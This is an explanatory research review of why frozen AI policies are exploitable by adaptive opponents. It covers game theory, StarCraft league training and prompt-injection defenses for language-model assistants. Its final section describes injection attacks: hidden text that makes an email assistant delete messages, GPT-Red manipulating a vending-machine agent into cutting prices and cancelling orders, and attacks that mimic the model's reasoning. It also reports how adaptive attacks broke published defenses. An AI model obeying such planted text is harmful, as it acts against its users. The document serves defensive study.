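# Predictability of bounded AI systems as a weakness against adaptive opponents

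## Bounded AI systems, predictability and exploitation

A bounded AI system does a specified task with limited time, resources and scope, and has no aims beyond the task. Examples include machine translators, programs that play Go, and programs that schedule police patrols at an airport. Developers usually train such a system, test it, and release it with a frozen policy, meaning that the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does stays the same for as long as that version is in use. A frozen policy keeps test results valid, but it also helps an adaptive opponent, which is a person or program that watches or queries the system and changes its own behavior to exploit what it finds. Once such an opponent has found a situation in which the system loses, it can recreate the situation and keep winning until somebody changes the system.

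Some policies lose nothing even when an opponent knows them completely, and much of game theory concerns how to find them. Whether predictability hurts a system depends on the task and the kind of flaw the opponent has found.

### Bounded services and frozen policies

Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, describes advanced AI as a collection of bounded systems. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a large and growing set of systems that each do some task for a client. Developing new services is one of these tasks. Each service aims at a limited result and uses limited resources and time. Earlier writing had often imagined a single powerful agent that pursues its own goals and rewrites itself to pursue them better.

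Translation is Drexler's standard example of a bounded task. The system takes in text, produces a version in another language, and is done. It may still know a great deal about the world, since the bound applies only to the task and a better grasp of chemistry or human motives would improve the translation. A bounded system can also be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a talk with the same title as the later report, Drexler (2018) counted self-driving cars as agents because they plan and make decisions, and argued that agents can pursue bounded tasks with bounded goals. For him, the important difference was the standard by which a system ranks its actions. *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, describes services as having an objective for the task at hand, and agents in the older picture as having a "global utility function", with resources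 and autonomy among their default goals.

The model's separation of learning from performance matters most here. People usually learn and perform together, but the two can be separated. Drexler imagined an expert who can no longer form long-term memories but still solves hard problems brilliantly. In machine learning the separation is routine. A training process produces a system that then runs without it, so each released version can be, in his phrase, a "fixed, stable software object". Developers can pool the experience of many deployed copies, train a successor centrally, test it and release it as an upgrade, so behavior changes only when a new version is released.

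This is a large advantage for testing. Suppose developers run a version through ten thousand trial cases and it fails three of them. If the policy is frozen, customers get exactly the system the developers tested, and the failure rate should carry over to real use wherever real cases resemble the trial cases. If the system kept learning after release, every update would produce a policy that nobody had examined. Drexler regarded fairly predictable behavior as fundamental to controlling AI, and warned that a system that learns as it acts is changeable and so potentially unstable.

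A test result holds for cases drawn from the same distribution as the test cases, but an adaptive opponent chooses the cases. An error that occurs in one situation out of a million hardly matters when situations arise by chance, but it matters a great deal once an opponent can create that situation at will.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) observed in *Adversarial Policies* that the standard practice for safety-critical systems is to validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. But an attacker can treat a frozen opponent as part of the environment. Let $T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)$ be the rule that gives the next state of the game from the current state $s$, the attacker's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$. If the victim always draws $a_\nu$ from the same policy $\pi_\nu$, the attacker can fold that policy into the rule, which leaves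 an ordinary single-player learning problem. Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) is a general method for such problems. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's code, only the chance to play against it many times.

### Best response, value and exploitability

Game theory gives an exact measure of how much an opponent can gain from this predictability in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other side's loss.

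A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state a probability for every available action. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action; a policy that spreads it is a mixed strategy. Let $u(\pi, \sigma)$ be the system's average payoff when it plays $\pi$ and the opponent plays $\sigma$. The opponent's average payoff is then $-u(\pi, \sigma)$, and its best response to $\pi$ is whichever policy makes $u$ smallest:

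$$b(\pi) = \arg\min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021), a doctoral thesis on game-playing programs, shows that there is always a deterministic best response. An opponent who knows the policy it faces therefore does not need to randomize.

A cautious designer would pick the policy whose worst case is least bad. Schmid illustrates this with two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the reply; the other wins a rook against almost every reply and loses the queen to a single one. Worst-case reasoning favors the pawn. Applied to whole policies, it gives the value of the game, and John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the value is the same from either side:

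$$v^* = \max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma) = \min_{\sigma} \max_{\pi} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

On the left, the system commits to a policy and the opponent replies with full knowledge of it. On the right, the opponent commits first. The two are equal by the minimax theorem. Karlin and Peres (2015) explain in *Game Theory, Alive* that each player can secure the value on average even if the other knows their strategy, so a frozen system with an optimal policy could publish it without lowering the average result it can guarantee.

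Policies that fall short of optimal have a measurable gap. Exploitability is how much worse a policy does against its best response than an optimal policy would do against its own:

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

*Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022), a paper on computing optimal strategies, uses this definition for games small enough to write as a table of payoffs. For programs that play both seats of a game, researchers usually average the gap over the two seats. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability* that the two game values then cancel, so one can compute the average without first solving the game.

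Finding the best response still requires a pass through the entire game tree. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has around $10^{160}$ decision points, and Go has more. Timbers and colleagues therefore trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and used its winnings to estimate what a best response would win. This estimate is a lower bound, because a better attacker might win more. Their chess attacker learned to beat a program at an early stage of its training, after 50,000 batches of games, but did not learn to beat versions trained on 100,000 or more. They suspected that the attacker never won a first game against these versions to learn from. A failed attack of this kind is therefore weak evidence that a policy is sound.

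Exploitability has other limits as a measure. Schmid notes that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line scores the same as a program that always resigns, since a perfect opponent beats both every time. The score doesn't reflect how hard the losing line is to find, which may be most of what matters for a deployed system. Timbers and colleagues suggest counting the training that an attacker needs. The guarantees also apply only to two-player zero-sum games. Gleave and colleagues left driving out of their experiments because even an optimal policy may be exploitable in a task where the parties partly cooperate.

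### Matching pennies

The smallest game that shows the effect of predictability is matching pennies. Each player puts down a penny, heads or tails, without seeing the other's. Let the system win when the pennies match and the opponent win when they differ. The system's payoffs are:

| | Opponent plays heads | Opponent plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **System plays heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **System plays tails** | −1 | +1 |

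Suppose the system plays heads with probability $p$. Against heads it earns $p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$ on average, and against tails it earns $1 - 2p$. An opponent who knows $p$ picks the worse of these for the system, which leaves it with $-|2p - 1|$. The value of the game is 0, so the exploitability is

$$\delta(p) = |2p - 1|$$

A system that always plays heads has $p = 1$ and an exploitability of 1, because an opponent who has learned the habit plays tails and wins every round. At $p = 0.6$ the opponent still plays tails every time, but the system wins 40 rounds in a hundred and loses 60, for a net loss of 20 pennies. If the system plays by flipping a fair coin ($p = 1/2$), no opponent can do better than break even on average, however long it has studied the system.

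The coin-tossing policy is just as frozen as the policy of always playing heads. The opponent may know that the coin is fair and that the system will always toss it, but must not be able to predict the next toss. Playing heads and tails equally often is not enough, because a system that alternated them would lose every round to anyone who noticed the pattern.

An optimal policy protects against the worst opponent but may fail to exploit most of a bad opponent's mistakes. Against an opponent who always shows heads, the fair coin only breaks even, while a system that noticed the pattern could win every round. Timbers and colleagues measured the same effect in Leduc poker, a miniature version of poker used in research. They trained one agent with a standard reinforcement-learning method, and it was slightly more exploitable than a player that acts entirely at random. A program with a nearly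 optimal policy, whose own exploitability was about 0.00001, beat this agent but took only about 30 percent of the available reward. In the dice game Liar's Dice, the figure was 87 percent.

### Predictable choices and repeatable errors

The word "predictable" covers two weaknesses that call for different treatment.

Always playing heads is a predictable choice, meaning an action that harms the system only because the opponent can foresee it. Against an opponent who has learned nothing about the system and tosses a coin, heads does as well as tails. Randomizing prevents the harm because the opponent can no longer foresee the system's choice.

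A repeatable error is a mistake that a stable system makes every time the same situation is recreated, and it is a mistake even if no opponent predicts it. For example, a position in a board game might offer two moves. The sound move is worth 0 whatever the reply, while the blunder is worth −1 against one reply and 0 against the others. If the system blunders with probability $q$, its worst case is $-q$ and its exploitability is $q$. In matching pennies the exploitability fell to zero at an even mixture, but here every mixture that includes the blunder is exploitable, so the system has to stop blundering altogether. The opponent doesn't need to predict the blunder, because it sees the move on the board before replying. Prediction does help it steer the next game back to the same position. If the policy is frozen, the opponent can experiment for as long as it likes, which makes the error easy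 to find, and can then easily reuse it.

Gleave and colleagues tested simulated humanoid robots in a game where a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner's policy came from at least 680 million steps of self-play, in which it trained against copies of past opponents. The researchers froze this policy and trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner failed in 86 percent of episodes, against 47 percent with a normal blocker. When the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99 percent of the time, so the blocker was hardly obstructing it. Seeing the odd posture was enough to disrupt the runner's control of its own body. The blocker needed training to find postures that worked, since blockers that moved at random or not at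 all won less than 1 percent of episodes in this game. The runner's policy chose its actions partly at random, but this did not prevent these losses. Nobody had designed that randomness as a defense, but the result is what one would expect if the weakness was an error in the policy.

The weakness to look for depends partly on what the players can see. In games of perfect information, such as chess and Go, the players move in turn and see the whole position. One can work backward from the final positions to the start, choosing the best move in each. Concealment never helps, because the opponent sees each move before answering it. Some optimal policy is therefore always deterministic, as Schmid notes, and an optimal Go player need not randomize. Go is far too large for anyone to have computed such a policy, so every real Go program is an approximation with errors. When a program loses to an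 opponent that has studied it, an error is the likely cause. For instance, the Go program that Timbers and colleagues attacked confidently rated a position as won when it was lost under the scoring rules of computer Go.

Because poker hides the cards, good play has to mix, betting some weak hands and holding back some strong ones in the right proportions. A player who always bets with strong cards and never with weak ones in effect shows the cards to anyone who has watched for an hour. Schmid's simplest example is rock-paper-scissors, where any deterministic policy can lose every round but choosing uniformly at random breaks even on average against any opponent. A poker program may bluff at a rate that opponents can learn and may also misjudge what certain bets are worth. Its total losses would not show how much each weakness contributed. One way to separate them is to imagine that the opponent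 forgets everything it has learned about the system. The predictable choice then loses nothing, while the misjudgment still loses something each time the opponent happens on the right reply.

Designers of bounded systems can try several remedies. They can harden a system before release by finding its errors before opponents do and training them away. This is usually done by adversarial training, in which developers train the system on attacks found against it. Gleave and colleagues tried a simple form, in which further training protected a victim against the adversary it had met, but a second run of the same attack found a new adversary that beat it. Randomization makes a system's choices harder to predict, at least while the random draw stays secret. An ensemble combines several different systems in the hope that they do not all share the same error. A system that keeps learning during use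 is no longer a fixed target, but it also loses some of the assurance that testing gave. Human oversight lets people notice that the same trick keeps working and step in.

StarCraft and poker programs, airport patrols, language-model assistants and robotaxis have all faced opponents who study them, and their designers have used these remedies in various combinations. How much robustness did the remedies restore while the systems stayed bounded? Does any of the robustness still missing require persistent goal pursuit, meaning action toward an objective that carries over from task to task and shapes plans beyond any one of them?

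## StarCraft agents trained against opponents that search for their weaknesses

Gleave and colleagues trained a system against one adversary, but it remained vulnerable to new ones. League training searches for adversaries throughout training and keeps those it finds as permanent practice opponents.

The best-known league produced AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II. Two players gather resources, construct buildings, raise armies and fight in real time, and each sees only the parts of the map near their own units. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) report about $10^{26}$ possible choices at each step, in games that last around ten minutes and involve thousands of actions. As in Go, developers can only estimate a best response by training opponents.

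### Why self-play can go in circles

In plain self-play, a program trains against its own current version. Suppose StarCraft had only three plans, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A program that starts with A learns that C beats it and switches to C. It then switches to B, which beats C, and then to A, which beats B. The program is back where it began, even though each version beat the one before. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a blog post on the project, calls this forgetting, because the program can no longer beat opponents it used to beat.

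Fictitious self-play, an older remedy, trains the program against all its past versions, drawn with equal probability. Once A, B and C are in the pool in equal numbers, no single plan does better than break even against it. In two-player zero-sum games, the average of the policies approaches an optimal one if the program finds a true best response at each step.

Fictitious self-play, which trains a program against its past versions, is slow because many games are against old versions that the program already beats. Vinyals and colleagues compared it with plain self-play in a simplified version of their setup and rated the resulting agents on the Elo scale, where a higher number means more expected wins. Plain self-play produced the stronger agent, rated 1,519 compared with 1,143 for fictitious self-play. But that agent was also more prone to forgetting how to beat its past versions. Its lowest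 win rate against any of them averaged 46 percent over training, compared with 69 percent for fictitious self-play.

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argue that many real games share this structure. They picture a game as a spinning top, in which height stands for skill and width for the number of cycles among strategies of about equal skill. Where the top is wide, a program needs a population of opponents to make progress. Vinyals and colleagues found about 3 million cycles among the players of Protoss, one of StarCraft's three playable races, in AlphaStar's full league. They counted only cycles in which each player beat the next at least 70 percent of the time.

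### Main agents and exploiters

All the agents in AlphaStar's league start from networks that imitate human play, which DeepMind trained on 971,000 recorded games. Reinforcement learning then improves them. From time to time the training program saves a frozen copy of an agent, called a player, and adds it to the league for others to practice against. The agents have three roles, with different rules for opponents, saving and resetting:

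| Role | Opponents | When a frozen copy joins | Reset to human imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% self-play; 50% all past players; 15% past main agents it can no longer beat, and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, plus their earlier copies when it wins under 20% of games | After beating all the main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
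| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

Training is meant to produce strong main agents, and the exploiters exist to make them better. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the current main agents, while league exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can handle. Neither kind has to be good in general, and an exploiter that wins with one odd trick may lose to anyone who knows it. DeepMind compares exploiters to a friend who helps a player practice by attacking the player's weak spots and doesn't mind losing to everyone else.

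The resets keep the exploiters varied. An exploiter that has found one winning trick would probably keep refining it. Resetting it to what it learned by imitating human players restores a broad range of strategies, from which it may find a different trick. A frozen copy of the exploiter stays in the league, so the old trick isn't lost.

### Choosing the next opponent

With hundreds of players in a league, an equal draw would rarely pick the few that cause trouble. AlphaStar uses prioritized fictitious self-play, which weights each past player by how the learning agent does against it. If the agent beats player $B$ with probability $x_B$, it meets $B$ next with probability

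$$P(B) = \frac{f(x_B)}{\sum_C f(x_C)}$$

where the sum runs over all the candidates $C$. The usual weighting is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$ for some positive $p$. Opponents that the agent always beats get a weight of zero, and a larger $p$ concentrates the games on the hardest ones. The alternative $f(x) = x(1-x)$ favors opponents of about the agent's own strength. Vinyals and colleagues used it for main exploiters and for main agents that were struggling, since an agent learns little from an opponent it never beats.

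Take an agent with three past opponents, which it beats in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games, and let $p = 2$. The weights are $0.1^2 = 0.01$, $0.5^2 = 0.25$ and $0.8^2 = 0.64$, which add up to 0.90. Dividing each by the total gives the first column of probabilities below:

| Agent's win rate | Hardest first, $(1-x)^2$ | Even matches, $x(1-x)$ | Equal draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 18% | 33% |
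| 50% | 28% | 50% | 33% |
| 20% | 71% | 32% | 33% |

The effect is larger in a big league. Suppose an agent beats 899 players 95 percent of the time and a single exploiter 5 percent of the time. If all opponents were drawn equally often, the exploiter would get one game in 900, and ignoring it would barely affect the agent's average. With the weighting used in the first column, the exploiter gets about 29 percent of the games. Training then pushes the agent to improve its worst case within the league, as the minimax calculation does for a whole game.

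### The 2019 results

For each of the game's three races, DeepMind's league had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters, making twelve learning agents in all. They trained for 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players. DeepMind then entered the three main agents on Battle.net, the game's official matchmaking service, where they won 61 of their last 90 games. They were rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players.

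Vinyals and colleagues trained smaller leagues on one map with one race to see what the exploiters contributed. They compared the leagues by relative population performance, a score for one league against another when each side plays its best mixture of its own agents. A league of main agents alone scored 6 percent. Adding main exploiters raised the score to 35 percent, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 62 percent. The main agents' Elo rating also rose, from 1,540 to 1,693 and then 1,824. This is good evidence that exploiters help. But the score depends only on games between existing agents, so a weakness that none of them has found would not affect it.

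The test on Battle.net had a related limit. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts against whomever the service picked, and these conditions, Vinyals and colleagues write, "do not directly measure its susceptibility to exploitation under repeated play." DeepMind stopped an earlier round of tests when the anonymity broke down after 50 games, and it spread the final games over several accounts partly to avoid recognition. The rating therefore measures how AlphaStar does against strong players who don't know they are facing it. An adaptive opponent would have known which account to look for, studied its games and played it again. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, said in DeepMind's post that he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

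Vinyals and colleagues did find two signs that the main agents were becoming more robust. As training went on, the main agents beat more of 17 test agents that had been kept out of the league and trained to follow hand-picked plans. The main exploiters also did worse over time, as expected if the main agents had fewer weaknesses left to find.

### Uncommon strategies and tired exploiters

In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues at Tencent (2023) studied AlphaStar's recorded Battle.net games and found that Grandmaster players had easily beaten it with uncommon strategies. One was the cannon rush, in which a player builds defensive cannons next to the opponent's base in the first minutes. AlphaStar often missed such plans because it rarely sent units to see what its opponent was doing.

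Huang and colleagues also built a smaller copy of AlphaStar's league and ran it for ten days. Its exploiters gradually stopped finding weaknesses. The researchers suggest that an exploiter that starts from human imitation and searches freely is less and less likely to beat a main agent that keeps improving. This is plausible because, by their estimate, AlphaStar's main agents trained for about 190 billion steps each, while a main exploiter started over after at most 4 billion. If they are right, exploiters may fail for lack of time even when the main agent still has serious weaknesses. However, DeepMind's larger league may have behaved differently.

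Their own system, ROA-Star, gives most exploiters a direction. The researchers grouped recorded human games into 193 strategies, and each directed exploiter follows one of them until its next reset:

- Half of the exploiters start from human imitation and practice strategies that the main agent carries out badly, which usually means that it has hardly explored them.
- Another 30 percent start as copies of the current main agent and refine one of its most successful strategies, looking for mistakes in the details of play.
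- The remaining 20 percent search freely, as in AlphaStar.

ROA-Star also learns to predict what the opponent is building out of sight, and gets a reward when scouting improves the prediction. This lets a frozen policy respond to an unusual plan during the game. Adding prediction and scouting to the AlphaStar copy raised its win rate from 22 to 52 percent against a test opponent that always used the same plan, based on units called stalkers.

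Huang and colleagues then played the main agents from both ten-day leagues against every player in the two leagues. ROA-Star won 84 percent of its games on average, and the AlphaStar copy won 70 percent. The copy's average largely hid a nearly total defeat by one opponent. Against its most difficult opponent, ROA-Star still won 44 percent of its games, while the copy won 1 percent.

A smaller league can also fail because its agents settle on too few strategies. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) copied AlphaStar's setup in *TStarBot-X* with about a thirtieth of its training throughput. In several attempts, the main agent settled on one of two early attacks within days. They got more variety by starting the exploiters from separate models trained on human games that featured particular units or strategies.

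### Twenty games against the same professional

Huang and colleagues also ran the test that DeepMind had left out. Three professionals each played 20 games against ROA-Star, split across two sessions a week apart. They could watch replays during the breaks, and the researchers encouraged them to look for the agent's weaknesses in different ways. Two chose to be paid three times as much for a win as for a loss.

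ROA-Star drew two of the series 10–10 and won the third 12–8. Huang and colleagues conclude that the professionals found no strategy that could beat it consistently. But its win rate fell as the professionals learned. It won at least three of its first five games against each player, so in each drawn series it won at most seven of the remaining fifteen. It began the twentieth game with the same policy as the first. No single trick beat it every time, which is an improvement on earlier systems that lost to simple exploits. Twenty games are too few to show whether the decline would have stopped.

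People also learn during a series in competitive Pokémon. *VGC-Bench* (2025) reports on an agent that won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. Strong players could still adapt and beat it after enough games. Trained exploiters did better than the people, winning about 100 percent of their games against the top-rated agent in each of four settings after 3 million training steps.

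### New attackers against hardened policies

Human opponents tire and stop playing, so a harder test is to freeze the finished policy and train a new attacker against it. In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) ran this test in two small games. They trained a policy for 25 million steps against a population of opponents that differed only in their random starting points. Each attacker then trained for up to 50 million steps.

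In Laser Tag, where two players on a grid try to hit each other with light beams, attackers needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat policies trained by plain self-play. Against a policy trained with 80 opponents, they needed almost twice as many. That protection required much more training, because every opponent has to train as long as the policy it is helping. Training with 80 opponents took about 2 billion steps in all, while the attacker still needed fewer than 30 million. Attackers that kept training eventually beat the policies trained with many opponents on average. Attacks on the self-play policies instead became less effective with long training, which Czempin and Gleave attribute to instability in how the attackers learned.

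The second game, Simple Push, has only a handful of broad strategies. Training against two opponents gave clear protection, and adding more brought no noticeable improvement. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the population size a system needs depends on how many high-level strategies the game has. They also point out that a developer can limit how many games an outsider can play against the system. A population that only doubles the attacker's work could then be enough.

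Ordinary match results are a poor guide to how a system will do in such tests. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), which studies agents for a digital card game, found agents that were closely matched against each other but 28 points apart against an opponent trained to exploit them. The study ran only one such attack per defense, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Opponents the league never contained

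Let $L$ be the set of opponents in a league, and $u(\pi, \sigma)$ the average payoff of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, as before. The worst result inside the league can never be lower than the worst result against all possible opponents:

$$\min_{\sigma \in L} u(\pi, \sigma) \;\geq\; \min_{\sigma} u(\pi, \sigma)$$

The difference between an agent's results against its league and its results against an outside opponent can be as large as the game allows. In a league that contains only rock and paper, an agent that always plays paper never loses, since it beats rock and ties with itself, but it loses every round to an opponent that plays scissors.

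Policy-space response oracles, a general method that Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), shows when a league could close this gap. The method starts with a small set of policies and a table of how they do against each other. It then repeatedly uses the table to compute a mixture of the policies, trains a best response to that mixture, adds the response to the set and updates the table. In rock-paper-scissors, if the set starts with only rock, the best response is paper. The best mixture of rock and paper is paper alone, so the method adds scissors next. The mixture then becomes one third of each, and no new policy can beat it on average.

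In a finite game with exact best responses, reaching this stopping point proves that no opponent can gain, including opponents that were never in the set, because the search would have found any that could. In StarCraft, reinforcement learning finds only approximate best responses, so the search can miss an opponent that could gain. The falling success of AlphaStar's exploiters is therefore only weak evidence that its agents had become harder to exploit.

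Training against opponents that search for weaknesses can still be useful when it gives only partial protection. *Learning to Contest* (2026) applied this method to a task in which agents share a resource and a free-rider tries to take too much. Lower exploitability scores are better, and an unprotected policy scores 6. Policies trained against a growing pool of learned exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51, while those trained against one fixed adversary scored between 1.90 and 2.24.

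Other work tries to make the search more varied. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, Samvelyan (2024) looked for weaknesses in a program that plays simulated football. His method divides the field into 160 cells by the position of the ball and keeps, for each cell, the situations where the program falls furthest short of a reference policy. It then alters these situations slightly to find worse ones. This produces a map of many different weaknesses, whereas an ordinary attacker might keep using the first one it found. The map still covers only the features the researcher chose to divide up.

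Developers may anticipate a strategy but not test the form of it that an opponent later uses. One of DeepMind's 17 test agents was trained to carry out a cannon rush, but Grandmaster players on Battle.net still beat AlphaStar with cannon rushes.

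## Language-model assistants trained against automated attackers

In 2026 OpenAI used a method related to league training to harden a commercial language-model assistant that reads a user's email, searches the web, edits files and operates other software. The assistant has much broader abilities than a StarCraft agent, but each request is still a bounded task set by someone else. Its opponents include anyone who can put text where the assistant will read it.

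### Prompt injection

A language model receives both instructions and information as text. *AutoPI* (2026), a study of automated attacks, divides what an assistant reads into three parts: a system prompt $s$ from the developer, a message $u$ from the user, and data $d$, such as web pages, documents and the output of other software. The assistant should follow $s$ and $u$ and treat $d$ only as information. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in $d$ that the assistant mistakes for an instruction. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hidden line in an online PDF that makes an email assistant delete its user's messages. Jailbreaks are a related problem in which the user is the attacker and wants help that the developer has forbidden.

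Developers train their models to rank these sources, with the developer's instructions above the user's and both above anything else the assistant reads. The model learns this ranking from examples and sometimes gets it wrong.

The weights of a released model (the numbers set during training) stay the same from one conversation to the next. An attacker can therefore try hundreds of wordings on a private copy of the assistant and send the victim only the one that worked. The assistant is in much the same position as the Go program that Timbers and colleagues attacked. The assistant's answers vary somewhat from run to run, which affects how often a given wording works, but obeying planted text is a repeatable error.

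OpenAI tried such an attack on a vending machine in its office, as Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) report in *GPT-Red*. A language-model agent ran the machine, chatted with customers, set prices and ordered stock. The attacker was GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI had trained to find prompt injections. GPT-Red first practiced on a simulation of the agent, then achieved all three goals OpenAI had given it: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, get the agent to order something worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

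### Static and adaptive evaluation

A static evaluation runs a fixed list of attacks against a model and counts how many succeed. In an adaptive evaluation, the attacker sees the result of each attempt and tries again, up to some budget. Static evaluations are easy to run and repeat, but they only cover attacks that somebody has already written down, which a developer can train the model to resist or filter out.

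In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses against prompt injections and jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve defenses.

None of the attack methods was especially new. Each was a loop in which the attacker proposes some wordings, scores the results and uses the best to write the next batch. The team ran this loop in four ways: calculations on the model's internals, reinforcement learning, a search in which a language model rewrites promising attempts, and people, over 500 of whom entered an online contest. For each defense, the team picked the method that seemed most likely to work.

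Two of the defenses change only the text around the data. Spotlighting marks off the trusted parts with special symbols, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted part to keep the model on task. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking tasks, the standard fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against these defenses. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both, and contestants found 265 working attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One common trick presented the harmful step as something the assistant had to do first to finish the user's job, so reminding the model of that job doesn't protect against it.

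Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave the attacker plenty of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model. Their results show that the defenses can be broken, but reveal little about how hard that would be for an outsider who has a few dozen tries before somebody notices. The team also used different benchmarks for different defenses, so the rates can't be used to rank the defenses.

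A defense may score well on a static benchmark mostly because the benchmark's attacks are weak. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a simple filter, a second language model that deletes suspicious text before the assistant sees it. The filter cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 58 percent to zero. The researchers viewed the filter favorably, but they also concluded that the benchmarks' attacks were too weak and that the field needed adaptive ones.

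Defenders can adapt too, but doing so can increase false alarms. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked small open models that browse the web, using pop-ups that look like ordinary notices. When a detector called SnapGuard protected one type of agent, fixed pop-ups succeeded 16 percent of the time, but pop-ups revised over up to ten rounds succeeded 81 percent of the time. Retraining a different detector on the attack pages cut the success of fixed pop-ups against the same type of agent from 87 percent to zero, but raised false alarms on harmless pop-ups from 1 percent to 77 percent. Because those attacks were fixed, the result doesn't show how the retrained detector would do against another round of revision.

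A model can also pass an adaptive test because an attacker that learns from its successes never had any to learn from. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training models to resist injections, reports that this happened in most of its setups and expressly does not count it as robustness. Timbers and colleagues suspected the same problem with their chess attacker.

### How GPT-Red and its defenders train together

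Several of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on training a model on stored attacks. Collections of such attacks are small, and Wallace and colleagues argue that models quickly overfit to the patterns in them. In response, OpenAI built GPT-Red, an attacker that keeps producing new attacks as the defenders improve. The company started from GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and used about as much computing power on the attacker as on the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent commercial models.

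One round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The training program picks a task, a defender, a place where the attacker may plant text, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
2. The attacker drafts its text, tries it on the defender, looks at what the defender did, and revises.
3. The attacker submits a final version. Automatic checks reject it if it breaks the rules. It may change one web page or one tool's output, for instance, but not the files in which the user keeps standing instructions.
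4. The defender reads the final version in the middle of its task and carries on.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both sides.

The attacker earns its reward only if the final text obeys the rules and achieves the goal. The defender earns its reward for both ignoring the planted text and completing the user's task. If it didn't have to complete the task, it could score perfectly by refusing to read anything. Both sides can also lose the same round, if the attack fails but the defender doesn't complete the task. The training therefore isn't strictly zero-sum, and the minimax guarantees don't apply.

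OpenAI's first runs used a single defender, and the attacker often repeated a narrow class of attacks. An attacker with one trick that works gains little by looking for another. With several defenders, each resistant to different tricks, the attacker had to probe each one to find its particular weakness. Wallace and colleagues checked this by training an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replaying the attacks it had found for each one on the other eight. Many no longer worked, so the attacker had been tailoring them to each defender. Using a variety of defenders keeps the attacks varied, which is a different purpose from that of AlphaStar's league, where a variety of exploiters made the main agents robust.

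Continued learning on both sides also mattered. Attackers trained against a frozen defender got good at beating that defender but did worse against others. Defenders trained against a learning attacker became more robust than those trained against a frozen one, even when the frozen attacker could test and revise its attacks. Early attacks ordered the model to ignore its instructions, while some later ones imitated the assistant's own reasoning, so that the assistant treated the attacker's plan as its own.

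### OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6

OpenAI then mixed GPT-Red's attacks into the training of GPT-5.6, which it released in 2026. It had done the same with weaker attackers since GPT-5.2. Wallace and colleagues report several tests of the result.

In one test, GPT-Red attacked each model in scenarios from a 2025 contest for human attackers. OpenAI had kept these scenarios out of training. GPT-Red could query the model and revise its attacks. Its average success rate fell with each new model and was below 4 percent for GPT-5.6.

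A second group of tests used attacks, datasets and domains that GPT-5.6 had not seen in training. OpenAI sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back one dataset from each domain and the whole domain of software work. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of the attacks in these tests.

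After OpenAI corrected a grading error, the results showed that GPT-5.6 resisted all of the contest's original, human-written attacks. It also resisted 96 percent of attacks that imitate the model's reasoning, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5.1.

The 4 percent figure is probably the most favorable result. At the low end of the second range, planted text still worked almost half the time. Those attacks were designed to be unusually strong, and Wallace and colleagues note that ambiguous tasks and grading errors keep any model from a perfect score. They also ran the contest scenarios without a commercial product's extra protections, so real attackers might succeed less often. GPT-5.6 improved on software tasks it had never practiced defending, which is good evidence that it learned more than a list of tricks.

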